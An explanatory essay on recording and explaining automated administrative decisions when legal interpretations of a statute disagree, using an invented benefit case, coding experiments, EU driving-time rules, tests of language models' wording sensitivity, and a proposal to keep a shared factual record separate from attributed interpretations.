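# Explaining automated decisions when legal interpretations disagree: keeping the shared record apart from its interpretations

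## What an automated decision consists of, and where people disagree about it

An automated decision system is a computer system that makes decisions about people or organisations, or helps an official make them. Governments use such systems to set benefits, assess taxes and check compliance with regulations, and banks use them to grant or refuse credit. Each decision applies a rule to facts about someone's situation. When the rule comes from a statute, somebody has to settle what the statute means before a computer can apply it, and agencies, courts and the people affected often interpret the same words differently. How to record and explain a decision when interpretations differ is a question for both administrative law and computer science, which do not always use terms in the same way.

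*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) finds no consensus on how to define the system itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), counts any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision, including one that only recommends an outcome, summarises a file or matches data from other sources.

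Such a system may run coded rules or a learned model, and many run both. Coded rules are instructions a programmer writes in advance, such as reducing a payment by a set amount if earnings exceed a limit. A learned model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past cases, so nobody chose the weight of each fact by hand. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives a credit example that combines the two. A model fitted to data on past borrowers estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and a coded rule refuses the loan if the estimate exceeds a preset threshold.

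The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes the simplest systems, which only automate calculations or apply "straightforward" criteria from a law, such as a minimum age of 18. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's legislative drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, makes a related distinction between decisions on objective criteria and decisions that call for judgement, such as whether a person is fit and proper. Both distinctions are harder to draw than they seem, because a criterion can be purely arithmetical, leave no discretion to anyone, and still have several defensible meanings.

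### A benefit case with three readings

The following case is invented, and its statute belongs to no real country. A benefit pays 800 a fortnight (a period of two weeks), less 50 cents for each unit of earnings above 150. For earnings above that limit, then:

benefit due = 800 − 0.5 × (earnings − 150)

The statute bases the reduction on a claimant's earnings for the fortnight, but does not define when a wage counts as earnings for one fortnight rather than another.

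Nobody disputes the facts in this example, which covers two successive fortnights with days numbered 1 to 28. An employer issued a payslip of 1,400 for days 8 to 21, so seven of its 14 days fall in each fortnight. All the claimant's shifts were on days 8 to 14, and the employer paid the wage in the second fortnight. The agency paid a benefit of 500 in each fortnight.

There are at least three ways to read the statute. The agency might spread the wage evenly over the pay period, count it in the fortnight when the claimant did the work, or count it in the fortnight when the employer paid it.

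| Reading | Earnings counted, first fortnight | Benefit due, first fortnight | Earnings counted, second fortnight | Benefit due, second fortnight | Total due | Compared with the 1,000 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the pay period | 700 | 525 | 700 | 525 | 1,050 | The claimant is owed 50 |
| Counted when worked | 1,400 | 175 | 0 | 800 | 975 | The claimant owes 25 |
| Counted when paid | 0 | 800 | 1,400 | 175 | 975 | The claimant owes 25 |

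The totals differ by 75 because the first 150 of earnings does not reduce the benefit. Spreading the wage lets the claimant use that allowance twice, and half of the extra 150 is 75. But spreading would hurt someone who drew the benefit in only one of the two fortnights and did all the work in the other. It would put 700 of earnings into the fortnight without shifts, cutting that payment to 525 from the 800 due if wages were counted when worked.

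The last two readings give the same total but different amounts for each fortnight. If wages count when the work is done, the agency overpaid by 325 in the first fortnight and underpaid by 300 in the second. If they count when paid, it underpaid by 300 and then overpaid by 325. The invented statute lets the agency offset one fortnight against the other, so the debt is 25 either way. Real statutes may be less clear. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v. Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor*, a dispute over when a casual worker on youth allowance "earned" income, also raised the question of whether a debt is calculated across periods or separately for each one.

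### Explanation, justification and accountability

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. To be useful, it should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out alike. In the benefit case, the answers would include the payslip and its dates, but they could easily omit the reading of the statute, because it is already in the program and nobody enters it as an input.

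Tajouri and colleagues give a numerical example of an explanation for the refused loan, using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The score starts from a base of 0.4; low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The result is 0.8, which is over the threshold. This explanation may be accurate without telling the applicant why the threshold was set at that level. A justification answers that question by giving reasons to accept the decision as legitimate, for instance that the lender set the limit to protect borrowers from risks they cannot bear.

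Scholars differ on how explanation and justification relate. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as a part of justification, which must also show why the decision is right and just. Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer, whose work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, keep the two separate and hold that a justification must appeal to an outside norm, such as a law. Tajouri and colleagues drop that requirement and ask whether the reasons can win the recipient's considered agreement. This last dispute does not matter much for decisions under a statute, because the statute always provides an outside norm and the doubt is about what it means.

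The same paper's more important point is that an explanation in terms of norms reports which norms the designers built in and how they interpreted them, while a justification can appeal to a norm that played no part in the design, provided the result complies with it. Suppose the agency's program had counted wages when paid. The agency could still defend its claim for 25 by arguing that wages count when worked, since the total is the same. The claimant would then have a respectable justification but would wrongly believe that the program counted wages when worked.

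Accountability is the relation in which one party can demand such reasons from another. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Reuben Binns, under which A is accountable to B for some conduct if A owes B a justification for it and may face a sanction if B finds the justification inadequate. The paper then divides accountability into questions, including who is accountable, to whom, for what and by which standards. For Australian government programs, the first question has a legal answer. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects a provision that authorises automated decisions to nominate a responsible person, by position or title, and the law usually treats that person as having made the decision. The question about standards depends on legal interpretation, because an agency and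 a claimant who read a statute differently will hold the same conduct to different standards.

"Accountability" also has looser uses. Donia (2022), in *Normative Logics of Algorithmic Accountability*, finds five in the research literature: verification, representation, social licence, fiduciary duty and legal compliance. Binns's narrower sense, owing an answer to someone who can impose a consequence, best fits an appeal against a benefit decision.

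### Four kinds of disagreement

People who contest a decision may be contesting different things. Some disputes are about facts, such as which days the claimant worked, how much the employer paid, and when the money arrived. Evidence can settle these, at least in principle. Part of the trouble in the Australian litigation was factual. In submissions that the High Court of Australia (2026) has published, the appellant's own lawyers accept that Matthew Chaplin underreported income by giving after-tax figures.

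Other disputes are about causes. As a working guide, *Neutral Substrates* (Denise Case, 2026), a paper on records that opposed parties must share, treats a claim as causal if it asserts that one event, state or action brought about, prevented or contributed to another. The benefit case could give rise to such a dispute. The formula yields a payment of 500 for earnings of 750, but no reading in the table puts 750 in either fortnight. The claimant might blame faulty software and the agency a mistaken estimate, even if they agree on every date and amount.

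The three readings differ on what the law means. Further evidence about the claimant's work would not settle the disagreement, because everyone already accepts the same payslip, shifts and payment date.

People can agree that a decision was lawful and still disagree about whether it was right. Tajouri and colleagues describe the case of Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions, whose designers consider it fully lawful. Rejected applicants mostly do not contest that. They object that good students deserve a place on the course they choose and that the platform did not give them one. In a 2019 survey, 27 percent of students found it unfair. Somebody could also accept that the law counts wages when they are paid, and still think it wrong to pursue a claimant for 25 when the agency had set the payments itself. Case classes claims about legal compliance and claims about justification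 together as normative. Separating them is useful in practice because a court can settle what a statute means without settling whether the outcome was fair.

In practice the four kinds overlap. Australian ministers explained in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* that Centrelink, the benefits agency, had spread earnings across fortnights where it lacked detailed information about days and hours worked, so a gap in the facts had led to a choice of legal method. The High Court's 2026 ruling also made the counting rule depend on evidence. The Lawyer Mag reported in *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* that income counts in the fortnight it is received if a decision-maker cannot determine when the person earned or derived it. The invented case avoids this complication by fixing the dates of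 the shifts.

Case proposes to store these matters separately. A shared record, which Case calls the "substrate", contains what every party uses: what exists, what happened and when, and who asserted what. An interpretive layer contains legal, causal and evaluative claims, each with a named source. In the benefit case, the payslip, the shift dates, the date of the wage and the two payments of 500 would belong to the shared record, and the three readings would belong to the interpretive layer. The shared record could also state that the agency, on a certain date, asserted that wages count when paid. Such a statement is an attribution, which reports that a source made a claim without itself making that claim.

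### Who interprets a statute, and whom the reading binds

A legislature chooses the words of a statute and can amend them if it dislikes how others interpret them. The agency that administers the statute usually has to interpret it first. Its policies and instructions direct its staff, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies that legislation prevails over policy and that each rule they automate needs authority in legislation. Even so, the agency's interpretation determines a claimant's payment until somebody challenges it.

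That can take decades. The ministers' statement says the spreading of income lasted from the early 1990s to 2020 and calls it "a genuine misinterpretation of the law". Legal Aid NSW, in its *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), says the practice began in 2003 or earlier and caused a large number of unlawful debts. According to the ministers, the median affected debt was $330, and the average debt was 19 years old.

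Courts make the final decision on what the existing text means. In Chaplin's case, a tribunal ruled in 2024, and three judges of the Federal Court split two to one in 2025. On 17 June 2026 the High Court unanimously accepted the reading preferred by the Department of Social Services, which had stopped spreading years before. In a common-law country such as Australia, the highest court's reading binds the lower courts and tribunals, and agencies have to follow it in later cases under the same provision. A tribunal's decision binds the parties but has much less effect on anyone else. The legislature can displace even the highest court's reading by amending the provision.

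Programmers have no legal authority to interpret the law, but they can hardly avoid doing so. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, point out that when legal wording is ambiguous or incomplete, the programmer has to choose one interpretation for the program to apply. French agencies try to leave this choice to lawyers. According to *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for legislation, the agencies' lawyers write a specification that should make the necessary interpretations explicit, and programmers code from it, often without going back to the statute. Interviews inside one such agency suggested that this division of labour was artificial.

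Code can also keep applying an interpretation of a law after the law has changed. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on a system that cancelled income support automatically, without regard to the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's announcement of the report, *AUSTRALIA*, described a case in which the law had changed and the system had not. A programmer's interpretation does not bind courts, but the program applies it to every claim it handles until someone notices it and objects. Legally, the interpretation belongs to the official whom the legislation names as the decision-maker, who may never have seen the code that contains it.

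## Finding the interpretive choices hidden in coded rules

An official who is accountable for a program's interpretation of a statute must first find that interpretation, which programmers rarely state explicitly. It may depend on the choice of data field, a comparison operator or a missing branch. In the benefit case, programs for all three readings would apply the same formula. They would differ only in the line that selects a fortnight's wages, which would use the payment date, the shift dates or the pay period. A reader who did not already know about the dispute would probably think that line was a technical detail.

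A common recommendation is to automate only clear laws. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argues that code suits areas where officials have so little leeway that outcomes are predictable, such as personal income tax. Experiments in which several people code the same text give reason to doubt the assumption, made in much of the literature, that translating a clear law into code is straightforward.

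### When several people code the same law

In late 2020 three legally trained research assistants in Australia spent two weeks turning parts of the country's Copyright Act into code. They belonged to a project run with Data61, part of the national science agency, and had worked together before. They wrote in Turnip, a language of if-then rules. Turnip can mark a conclusion as obligatory, permitted or prohibited, and can rank one rule above another so that an exception overrides a general rule. Coders first define basic terms, such as "the purpose is research or study", and build rules from them.

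In the first week each assistant worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement. The second week began with a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms, after which each worked alone on three different sections. They had up to seven and a half hours a week and left out case law. The researchers' software compared the assistants' files in pairs, dividing the number of matching terms by the average number of terms in the two files. If one assistant had 60 terms, another had 40 and 10 matched, the score would be 10 divided by 50, or 20 percent. The researchers scored rules in a similar way. They then cleaned the files by hand and repeated the comparison. The cleaning involved standardising names and tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

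| Average similarity between coders | First week | Second week, after agreeing key terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise in shared terms is not surprising, since the coders left the meeting with a common list. Yet coders who shared most of their vocabulary still matched on well under half of their rules. The 38.72 percent figure doesn't measure how far the three agreed about copyright law, because the software compared text and not meaning. It could count "if A or B, then C" as different from the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", which together have the same effect. It would also give a perfect score to two coders who had made the same mistake.

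Some of the differences mattered legally. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, while another split it into two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the merged version risked departing from the case law. The Act also lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, but one of the three coders left out the obligation.

The experiment had only three coders, and therefore three pairs to compare, so its percentages are little evidence about coders in general. The coders also worked on different sections each week, and no comparison group skipped the meeting, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the meeting from that of practice or of easier sections. It does show that legal training, a common language and an agreed vocabulary are not enough to make people write the same rules, since one counterexample can establish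 that.

Escher and colleagues tested the assumption about clear law more directly by giving 15 teams an excerpt from the United States Bankruptcy Code on debts that survive bankruptcy. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that used a debtor's answers to questions to predict whether the section applied.

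The excerpt covers debts from fraud, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student loans. Courts agree that these are separate categories, so a tool should assess each debt independently. Only two of the 15 tools did so, one from each kind of team. Several teams believed that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in a course, and others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. In the mixed teams, several law students described the structure correctly in conversation. But the outlines and flowcharts they drew often did not cover a person with several kinds of debt, and their partners filled the gap by guessing. In half of these teams, the law student did not help test the program.

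The phrase "undue hardship" in the same excerpt is open to interpretation. Bankruptcy does not normally cancel a student loan, except where repayment would impose such hardship. Most American courts apply the *Brunner* test, under which debtors must prove that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Other courts apply a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. None of the nine computer science teams recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six copied it into a question for the user, two took a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception and treated all student debt as permanent.

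Legal expertise helped all six mixed teams notice the ambiguity, but five resolved it by making the courts' tests stricter, because they wanted a rule that a computer could apply. The sixth referred the user to a lawyer. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a computer can compare an income with a number. Yet courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty.

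The participants were students or recent graduates working for a few hours, and the paper warns against applying its results to large commercial projects. The error rate of 13 in 15 is therefore a poor guide to how often a tax authority's software would be wrong. The causes of the errors seem more likely to recur, particularly where a lawyer hands over a specification and does not see it again. Participants' confidence in their tools was also a poor guide to quality. When asked whether court clerks could use their tool to decide cases, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said yes, and none of the six law students did.

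Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *Explainability by design*, concluding that legal coding is "a reliable process". Fourteen people coded seven Italian legal texts of between 673 and 2,344 characters. They corrected each other's work, then coded short scenarios to which software applied the coded law. The average error rate was 6 percent. Coding took about four seconds per character, or about two hours a page.

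This contradicts the other experiments less than it appears to. The organisers chose the 14 from a group of 30, keeping only those who had completed trial exercises correctly. The same people coded both the laws and the scenarios, and Cristani and colleagues expect that the error rate would rise if different people coded each. An error rate also assumes that there is a right answer. In one scenario a man poisons his brother after years of mistreatment, and the coders reached contradictory conclusions. A published encoding lists the mistreatment among the facts but contains no rule that uses it, and the result is life imprisonment. Another coder thought the mistreatment amounted to provocation, which reduces a sentence. The first coder had made a legal decision by leaving a fact unconnected to any rule, and checking that the program ran correctly would not have revealed it.

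### A lawful and unlawful driving log

A short rule that looks arithmetical can also hide a choice. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) limits the hours of lorry and coach drivers. Article 6(1) limits daily driving time to nine hours but lets a driver extend it to ten "not more than twice during the week". A week runs from 00.00 on Monday to 24.00 on Sunday. Daily driving time means all the driving between one rest period and the next, so it can begin on a Sunday and end on a Monday. If a driver extends the driving time in such a shift, the regulation does not specify which week's allowance the extension uses.

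In this invented log, a driver who does no work other than driving has been off since the previous weekend and starts on Wednesday at 18:00. On a night with nine hours of driving, the driver works two stretches of four and a half hours with a 45-minute break between them and finishes at 03:45. On a night with ten hours, the driver then takes another 45-minute break, drives for one more hour and finishes at 05:30.

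| Night shift | Driving hours | Week charged with an extension, by start of shift | Week charged with an extension, by end of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, Wednesday to Thursday | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 1, Thursday to Friday | 9 | none | none |
| Week 1, Friday to Saturday | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 1, Saturday to Sunday | 9 | none | none |
| Week 1 Sunday to week 2 Monday | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Week 2, Wednesday to Thursday | 10 | 2 | 2 |
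| Week 2, three further nights | 9 each | none | none |
| **Extensions in weeks 1 and 2** | | **3 and 1: unlawful** | **2 and 2: lawful** |

Nothing else in the log violates the 2006 text's limits on driving, breaks and rest. The driver rests for at least twelve and a half hours between shifts and for more than 45 hours between the two runs of work. The regulation also caps driving at 56 hours in a week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks. For these limits, the Sunday shift is split at midnight, so 5.25 hours of its driving count toward the first week and 4.75 toward the second. The weekly totals are 43.25 and 41.75 hours, or 85 together. An extension cannot be split between weeks because the rule counts whole shifts.

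Counting a shift in the week it ends can be worse for the driver. A driver might work one extended shift early in the first week, another that runs across the Sunday boundary, and two more in the second week. That driver would comply if the Sunday shift counted toward the first week, but would break the rule if it counted toward the second.

Other provisions of the regulation do not settle the point. Article 8(9) allows a weekly rest period that falls in two weeks to be counted in either week, but not both. A driver could argue by analogy that an extended shift should be treated the same way. An inspector could reply that the drafters could have granted this choice for shifts too, but granted it only for rest. Both arguments are reasonable, and a programmer does not have the authority to choose between them.

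Programmers have still had to choose an interpretation. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) reports that tachograph readers, the programs that analyse vehicles' driving records, make different choices. Some have a setting that assigns shifts so as to minimise the fine. The same log could therefore lead to a penalty in one inspector's software and none in another's. The encoding in the paper *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (2023) adds one to a counter when a driver ends an extended shift, so the shift counts towards the week in which it ends. For simplicity, it also assumes that every recording begins at the start of a week. This is reasonable in a paper, but working software that assumed it would miss any shift already under way when the week began.

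Writing the rule more precisely in code does not remove the problem. Guintchev and colleagues, who regard the week boundary as the most serious difficulty with Article 6(1), write the article as a function in Gallina, a formal language in which every expression has exactly one meaning. The function takes a list of a week's daily driving times and checks that none exceeds ten hours and at most two exceed nine. But the list contains durations without dates, so someone must assign the Sunday shift to one week or the other before the function runs. Computer-checked proof can guarantee that a program matches such a specification, but not that the specification matches what the legislature meant.

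### Language models as interpreters of law

If coders disagree about what the words of a rule mean, one option is to ask a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. In two opinions, the American federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and of "physically restrained". The argument in favour is that models are trained on far more everyday language than any judge has read, so their answers may reflect ordinary usage more objectively.

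In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answer depends on how a question is worded. They used 138 invented insurance disputes based on real contracts. In one, a car owner claims for a satellite navigation system damaged in an accident, and the dispute is over whether it counts as a car "accessory". They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, or 1,242 questions per model. One wording asked whether the insurance covered the person, "yes or no", and another reversed this to "no or yes". Others added a negation, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered lettered options in either order. Once the negations are allowed for, these changes should not alter the meaning of a model's answer.

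Slight changes in wording could lead the models to completely different conclusions. Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 American English speakers who had judged the same disputes, and found at best a moderate correlation. Only some models, in certain sizes and for certain wordings, correlated with the human answers. Purushothama and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Choi, which used machines to rephrase each of five scenarios 2,000 times and found that the answers again depended considerably on wording. A party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this by trying several questions and quoting the most convenient answer.

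These failure rates may not apply to current models. Fourteen of the fifteen models tested had weights anyone can download, and the other was GPT-4, which newer systems have long since overtaken. The tests were also limited to questions about insurance contracts, and no model had to turn a provision into code. The method still applies, and a team can easily repeat it on whatever model it uses to draft rules. If the model assigns the Sunday shift to different weeks under different wordings, the team has found an open question. If the answer never changes, the team has learned only that the model is consistent, since a model can repeat the same misreading in all nine wordings.

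### A procedure for locating the choices

The first step is to compare the statute and the code line by line, in both directions. Every condition in the code should rest on words in the statute or on a named legal authority, and every operative word in the statute should have some effect in the code. This comparison alone would have exposed the tool that ignored "undue hardship". It also works on large systems. Escher and colleagues cite Colorado's benefits system, which asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", although the word appeared in no law or administrative guidance.

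Definitions are the next place to look for interpretive choices. A statutory term can differ in meaning from everyday usage and from the same term in another statute, which the teams that borrowed "undue hardship" from disability law failed to notice. Ordinary words need the same attention. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* describes a driver who drives for one minute, stops for two, drives for another minute, and repeats this 135 times. Under the European rules, the stops do not count as driving and are too short to count as a break. After nine hours at the wheel, the driver has accumulated exactly four and a half hours of driving, the most the law permits without a break.

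The next step is to check how finely the code splits each condition. A single yes-or-no field for "research or study" makes it impossible to apply a later judgment that distinguishes research from study. Splitting every condition creates more terms that coders may name differently, but merging fine terms afterwards is easier than recovering a distinction that nobody recorded.

Each exception needs to be checked for which rule it limits and for what happens when more than one provision applies. In the bankruptcy excerpt, the hardship exception applies only to student loans, and the errors arose when teams let one kind of debt affect another or stopped at the first match. Limits that the statute does not state should also be listed. In the benefit case, the formula gives a payment of minus 125 for earnings of 2,000. Any sensible programmer would set the payment to zero, and nobody is likely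 to object, but the stated rule has no minimum, so adding one is an interpretive choice.

Each time period in the code can hide two interpretive choices, which are how to treat an event that crosses the period's boundary and which clock to use. European tachographs must record in UTC, the international time standard. A shift that ends in Madrid at 00:30 on a summer Monday ends at 22:30 on Sunday in UTC, so it crosses into Monday only if the program uses local time. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* reports that the tachographs in use ran on a computer clock that ignores leap seconds and differed from UTC by 27 seconds. Because the rules label each minute by the longest activity within it, a carefully constructed five-hour pattern counts entirely as driving on one clock and entirely as rest on the other. That case is artificial, but the paper also cites differences of around 8 percent in real recorded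 driving time.

A final sign of a hidden interpretive choice is a number that has replaced somebody's judgement. The poverty line in the bankruptcy tools is a typical case, because it is precise and official but does not appear in the provision. The Australian coders marked vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk and a note that a person had to interpret them. This is crude, but it keeps the question visible, whereas a threshold makes it look settled.

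Reading the code will not reveal every interpretive choice, so the next step is to run it and change one fact at a time. For the benefit program, a tester can move the payment into the first fortnight and leave the shifts and the payslip unchanged. If the program counts wages when paid, the amounts due change from 800 and 175 to 175 and 800. Under either of the other readings, they stay the same. Moving only the shifts, from days 8–14 to days 15–21, identifies a program that counts wages when worked. Moving only the pay period, to days 1–14, changes the result if the program spreads wages over that period. The tester needs to compare the amount for each fortnight as well as the final debt, because the final debt is the same under two of the readings.

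It also helps to have a second person code the provision without seeing the first version, and then to run both versions on the same cases. Comparing results avoids the weakness of the copyright experiment, in which rules with the same effect could count as different. Each difference in results is either a mistake, which the coders can correct, or an interpretive choice. Guintchev and colleagues ask who should be entitled to make these choices and how the public should learn of them. At a minimum, the coders should refer each choice to the official responsible for the decision and enter the answer in the record with its source and date, so that it is documented outside the code.

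| Where to look | Question to settle | Sign that somebody missed the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Is this the meaning the term has in this statute? | The definition comes from another area of law, or the program puts the legal phrase to the user unexplained |
| Splitting of conditions | Would a court treat these words as one condition or several? | One yes-or-no field covers words joined by "or" |
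| Scope of exceptions | Which rule does the exception limit, and what if several provisions apply? | The program stops at the first match, and no test case combines two |
| Time boundaries | Where does an event belong if it crosses the edge of a period, and by which clock? | Every test record begins neatly at the start of a period |
| Discretion | Who would judge this without the program, and on what considerations? | The code contains a number that appears in no legal source |

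Some signs of hidden interpretive choices concern the project as a whole. Two programs may produce different results from the same record even though both passed their tests. A settings menu may let the user choose how to count, which means the supplier found an ambiguity that nobody with legal authority has resolved. The lawyers may have approved a flowchart without trying the finished program. An empty list of open questions should also cause concern, since the nine teams that saw nothing ambiguous in "undue hardship" would have submitted an empty list too.

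## Deciding what the shared record may assert

After an official settles an interpretive choice, the agency still has to record the answer somewhere. Suppose the agency in the benefit case opens a file titled "overpayment of 25". The claimant, who thinks the statute spreads wages over the pay period, believes the agency owes 50. To write to the agency about the file, the claimant has to use a title that concedes the point in dispute. *Operational Identity* (2026), a companion to Case's paper on shared records, describes the general problem. If a system mixes the details that identify a case with conclusions about it, people may no longer be able to refer to the case without accepting the interpretation they are contesting.

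A case number would fix the title, but any database field can have the same fault. Case therefore proposes a general rule that a disputed causal or legal conclusion may appear in the shared record only if it is attributed to a source. The rule rests on a formal argument, which Case weakened considerably during 2026.

### What it takes for every party to use one record

A framework is a consistent, documented body of legal, causal or evaluative claims that a party brings to the record. For example, each of the three readings of the benefit statute would form a framework when combined with the payment formula. Case calls a framework admissible if it does not contradict itself, rests on evidence, and has a documented role in interpreting the record. Admissible frameworks may contradict each other.

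Case accepts that this admission test is not neutral. Somebody has to decide whether a framework qualifies, and an agency with a legal department can document a reading more easily than a claimant can. In an earlier version of the paper, the test required a "legitimate stance", such as a recognised legal jurisdiction or an established tradition of causal modelling. An agency could have used that wording to exclude a claimant's reading because no court had endorsed it yet. Australia's long misinterpretation of its own income rules shows that official recognition is a poor guide to which readings deserve consideration.

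The later conditions are an improvement because they do not require a framework to be right or officially approved. An agency can reduce the remaining bias by publishing its criteria, recording the reasons for each refusal and the name of the person who made it, and letting an advocacy organisation file one documented reading on behalf of many claimants. These steps would let outsiders see and challenge an exclusion, but they would not make the test neutral. A record could still be called neutral only among the frameworks that somebody admitted.

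The main requirement on the record is extension stability. Let S stand for everything the shared record asserts on its own account and F for a framework. S ∪ F means the two taken together, ⊢ means "entails", ⊬ means "does not entail" and ⊥ is a contradiction. A record has extension stability if, for every admissible framework F:

S ∪ F ⊬ ⊥

Adding any one admissible framework to the record produces no contradiction. The test never combines two frameworks. The three readings contradict one another, since each puts a different amount of earnings in the first fortnight, but each is consistent with the payslip, the shift dates, the date of the wage and the two payments of 500.

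A programmer could undo this stability by adding the field "earnings, first fortnight: 0". The number is correct only if wages count when they are paid, even though the entry looks like a fact. Anyone who combined the record with the view that wages count when the work is done would have to conclude that earnings in that fortnight were both 0 and 1,400.

Case's other requirement is interpretive non-commitment. A proposition p is "framework-variant" if the record plus one admissible framework entails p, while the record plus another entails not-p. In the benefit case, "Earnings in the first fortnight were 0" is framework-variant. A record satisfies interpretive non-commitment if, for every framework-variant p, it entails neither p nor not-p.

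Extension stability implies interpretive non-commitment. To prove this, suppose two admissible frameworks disagree about p, so that S ∪ F₁ ⊢ p and S ∪ F₂ ⊢ ¬p.

- If the record itself entails p, then S ∪ F₂ entails p as well as ¬p, which is a contradiction.
- If the record itself entails ¬p, then S ∪ F₁ entails ¬p as well as p, which is also a contradiction.

Either way, the record contradicts an admissible framework and is not stable. A stable record therefore cannot take a side on p.

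The proof assumes that adding premises never removes a conclusion. This is true of ordinary logic but not of languages in which an exception can override a general rule, such as Turnip, which the Australian copyright coders used. A team using such a language can keep the proof valid by ensuring that no rule in a framework can override an entry in the shared record.

Case defines a neutral record as one that meets both requirements, although the proof makes the second redundant. Case keeps both names because they describe different design faults: a record that asserts one side of a dispute, and a record to which some party cannot add its reading without contradiction. Designers should test for stability, because checking only for known disagreements can miss a problem. For example, none of the three readings entails that the claimant earned 750 in each fortnight, the figure that would explain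 the payments of 500. The readings therefore do not disagree about that figure, yet adding it to the record would contradict all of them.

### An eligibility denial recorded in two ways

Case's main example is an automated denial of eligibility. A model m produces a score for an applicant u, the system issues a denial d, and the institution cites a policy r. One way to record this is:

caused_by(score(u, m), denial(d))

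justified_by(denial(d), policy(r))

These entries state as fact that the score caused the denial and that the policy justified it. Suppose an auditor finds that the application lacked a required document and concludes that this, not the score, caused the denial. The auditor cannot add that conclusion without contradicting the record. The auditor could keep a separate, corrected copy, but then the parties would no longer share a record.

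The alternative starts with entries that identify the applicant, the decision, its time, the model and the cited policy. It then adds the disputed claims in a different form, where x is the source that made them:

Asserts(x, caused_by(score(u, m), denial(d)))

Asserts(x, justified_by(denial(d), policy(r)))

Case calls this technique reification. It turns a claim into an item that the record can describe, with a source and provenance. This works because "x asserts p" does not entail p, so the auditor can accept that the institution blamed the score and still deny that the score was the cause.

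The parties can all work from the same entries, with each then applying its own rule to draw a conclusion from what the record asserts. The institution may treat its stated reason as sufficient for its own purposes. An auditor may ask whether the cited policy applied, and the applicant may dispute that the stated reason caused the decision. A regulator enforcing a disclosure rule may need to know only that the institution gave a reason.

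An agency needs to keep the readings of a statute it has applied, even after a court rejects them. A ruling settles what the statute means for new decisions, but it does not change which reading the agency applied three years earlier, and nobody can explain the earlier decision without that reading.

Rulings are also less final than the objection implies, since a higher court can overturn them and a legislature can amend the statute. The shared record can therefore treat a ruling like other legal claims, by recording which court held what and when. Someone who thinks the court was wrong can still accept that entry.

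### Fields named reason, cause or violation

Databases often contain fields with names like "reason", "cause" or "violation", and banning them all would be impractical. Case's test is whether a field, whatever its name, makes a causal or normative claim without attributing it to anyone, given the database's design and how people use it. A policy's identifier or a model's score may be purely factual, but an unattributed entry stating that the policy justified the decision makes such a claim.

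To apply the test, a designer can write out the full sentence that a field stands for and ask whether someone who rejects the institution's conclusion could accept it. "Reason: low score" might mean "the decision letter gave a low score as the reason" or "a low score was the reason". An applicant who disputes the reason can accept only the first sentence.

The stored text is the same in both cases, so the designer must also check how people and programs use it. The field is an attribution if staff use it only to reprint what the letter stated, but it becomes a causal claim if a program counts the entries to report how many denials low scores caused. Similarly, a field called "violation" becomes a finding of guilt if a debt-recovery program starts collecting money whenever the field is "true", without checking who made the allegation.

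| Field and value | Claim it makes if unattributed | Entry that opposed parties could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: low score | The score caused the denial | The decision letter gave a low score as the reason |
| Violation: true | The applicant broke a rule | A named officer asserted on a given date that the applicant broke a specified rule |
| Policy: r | The institution cited policy r | No change needed |
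| Score: 0.41 | The model produced 0.41 | No change needed |
| Earnings, first fortnight: 0 | Wages count when paid | The employer paid 1,400 on a given day of the second fortnight |
| Overpayment: 25 | The claimant owes 25 | The agency claimed 25 from the claimant on a given date |

Ordinary words can be riskier as field names than legal terms. Most reviewers would question a field called "violation", but they would probably accept one called "earnings", even though the whole dispute over the benefit statute is about what counts as earnings.

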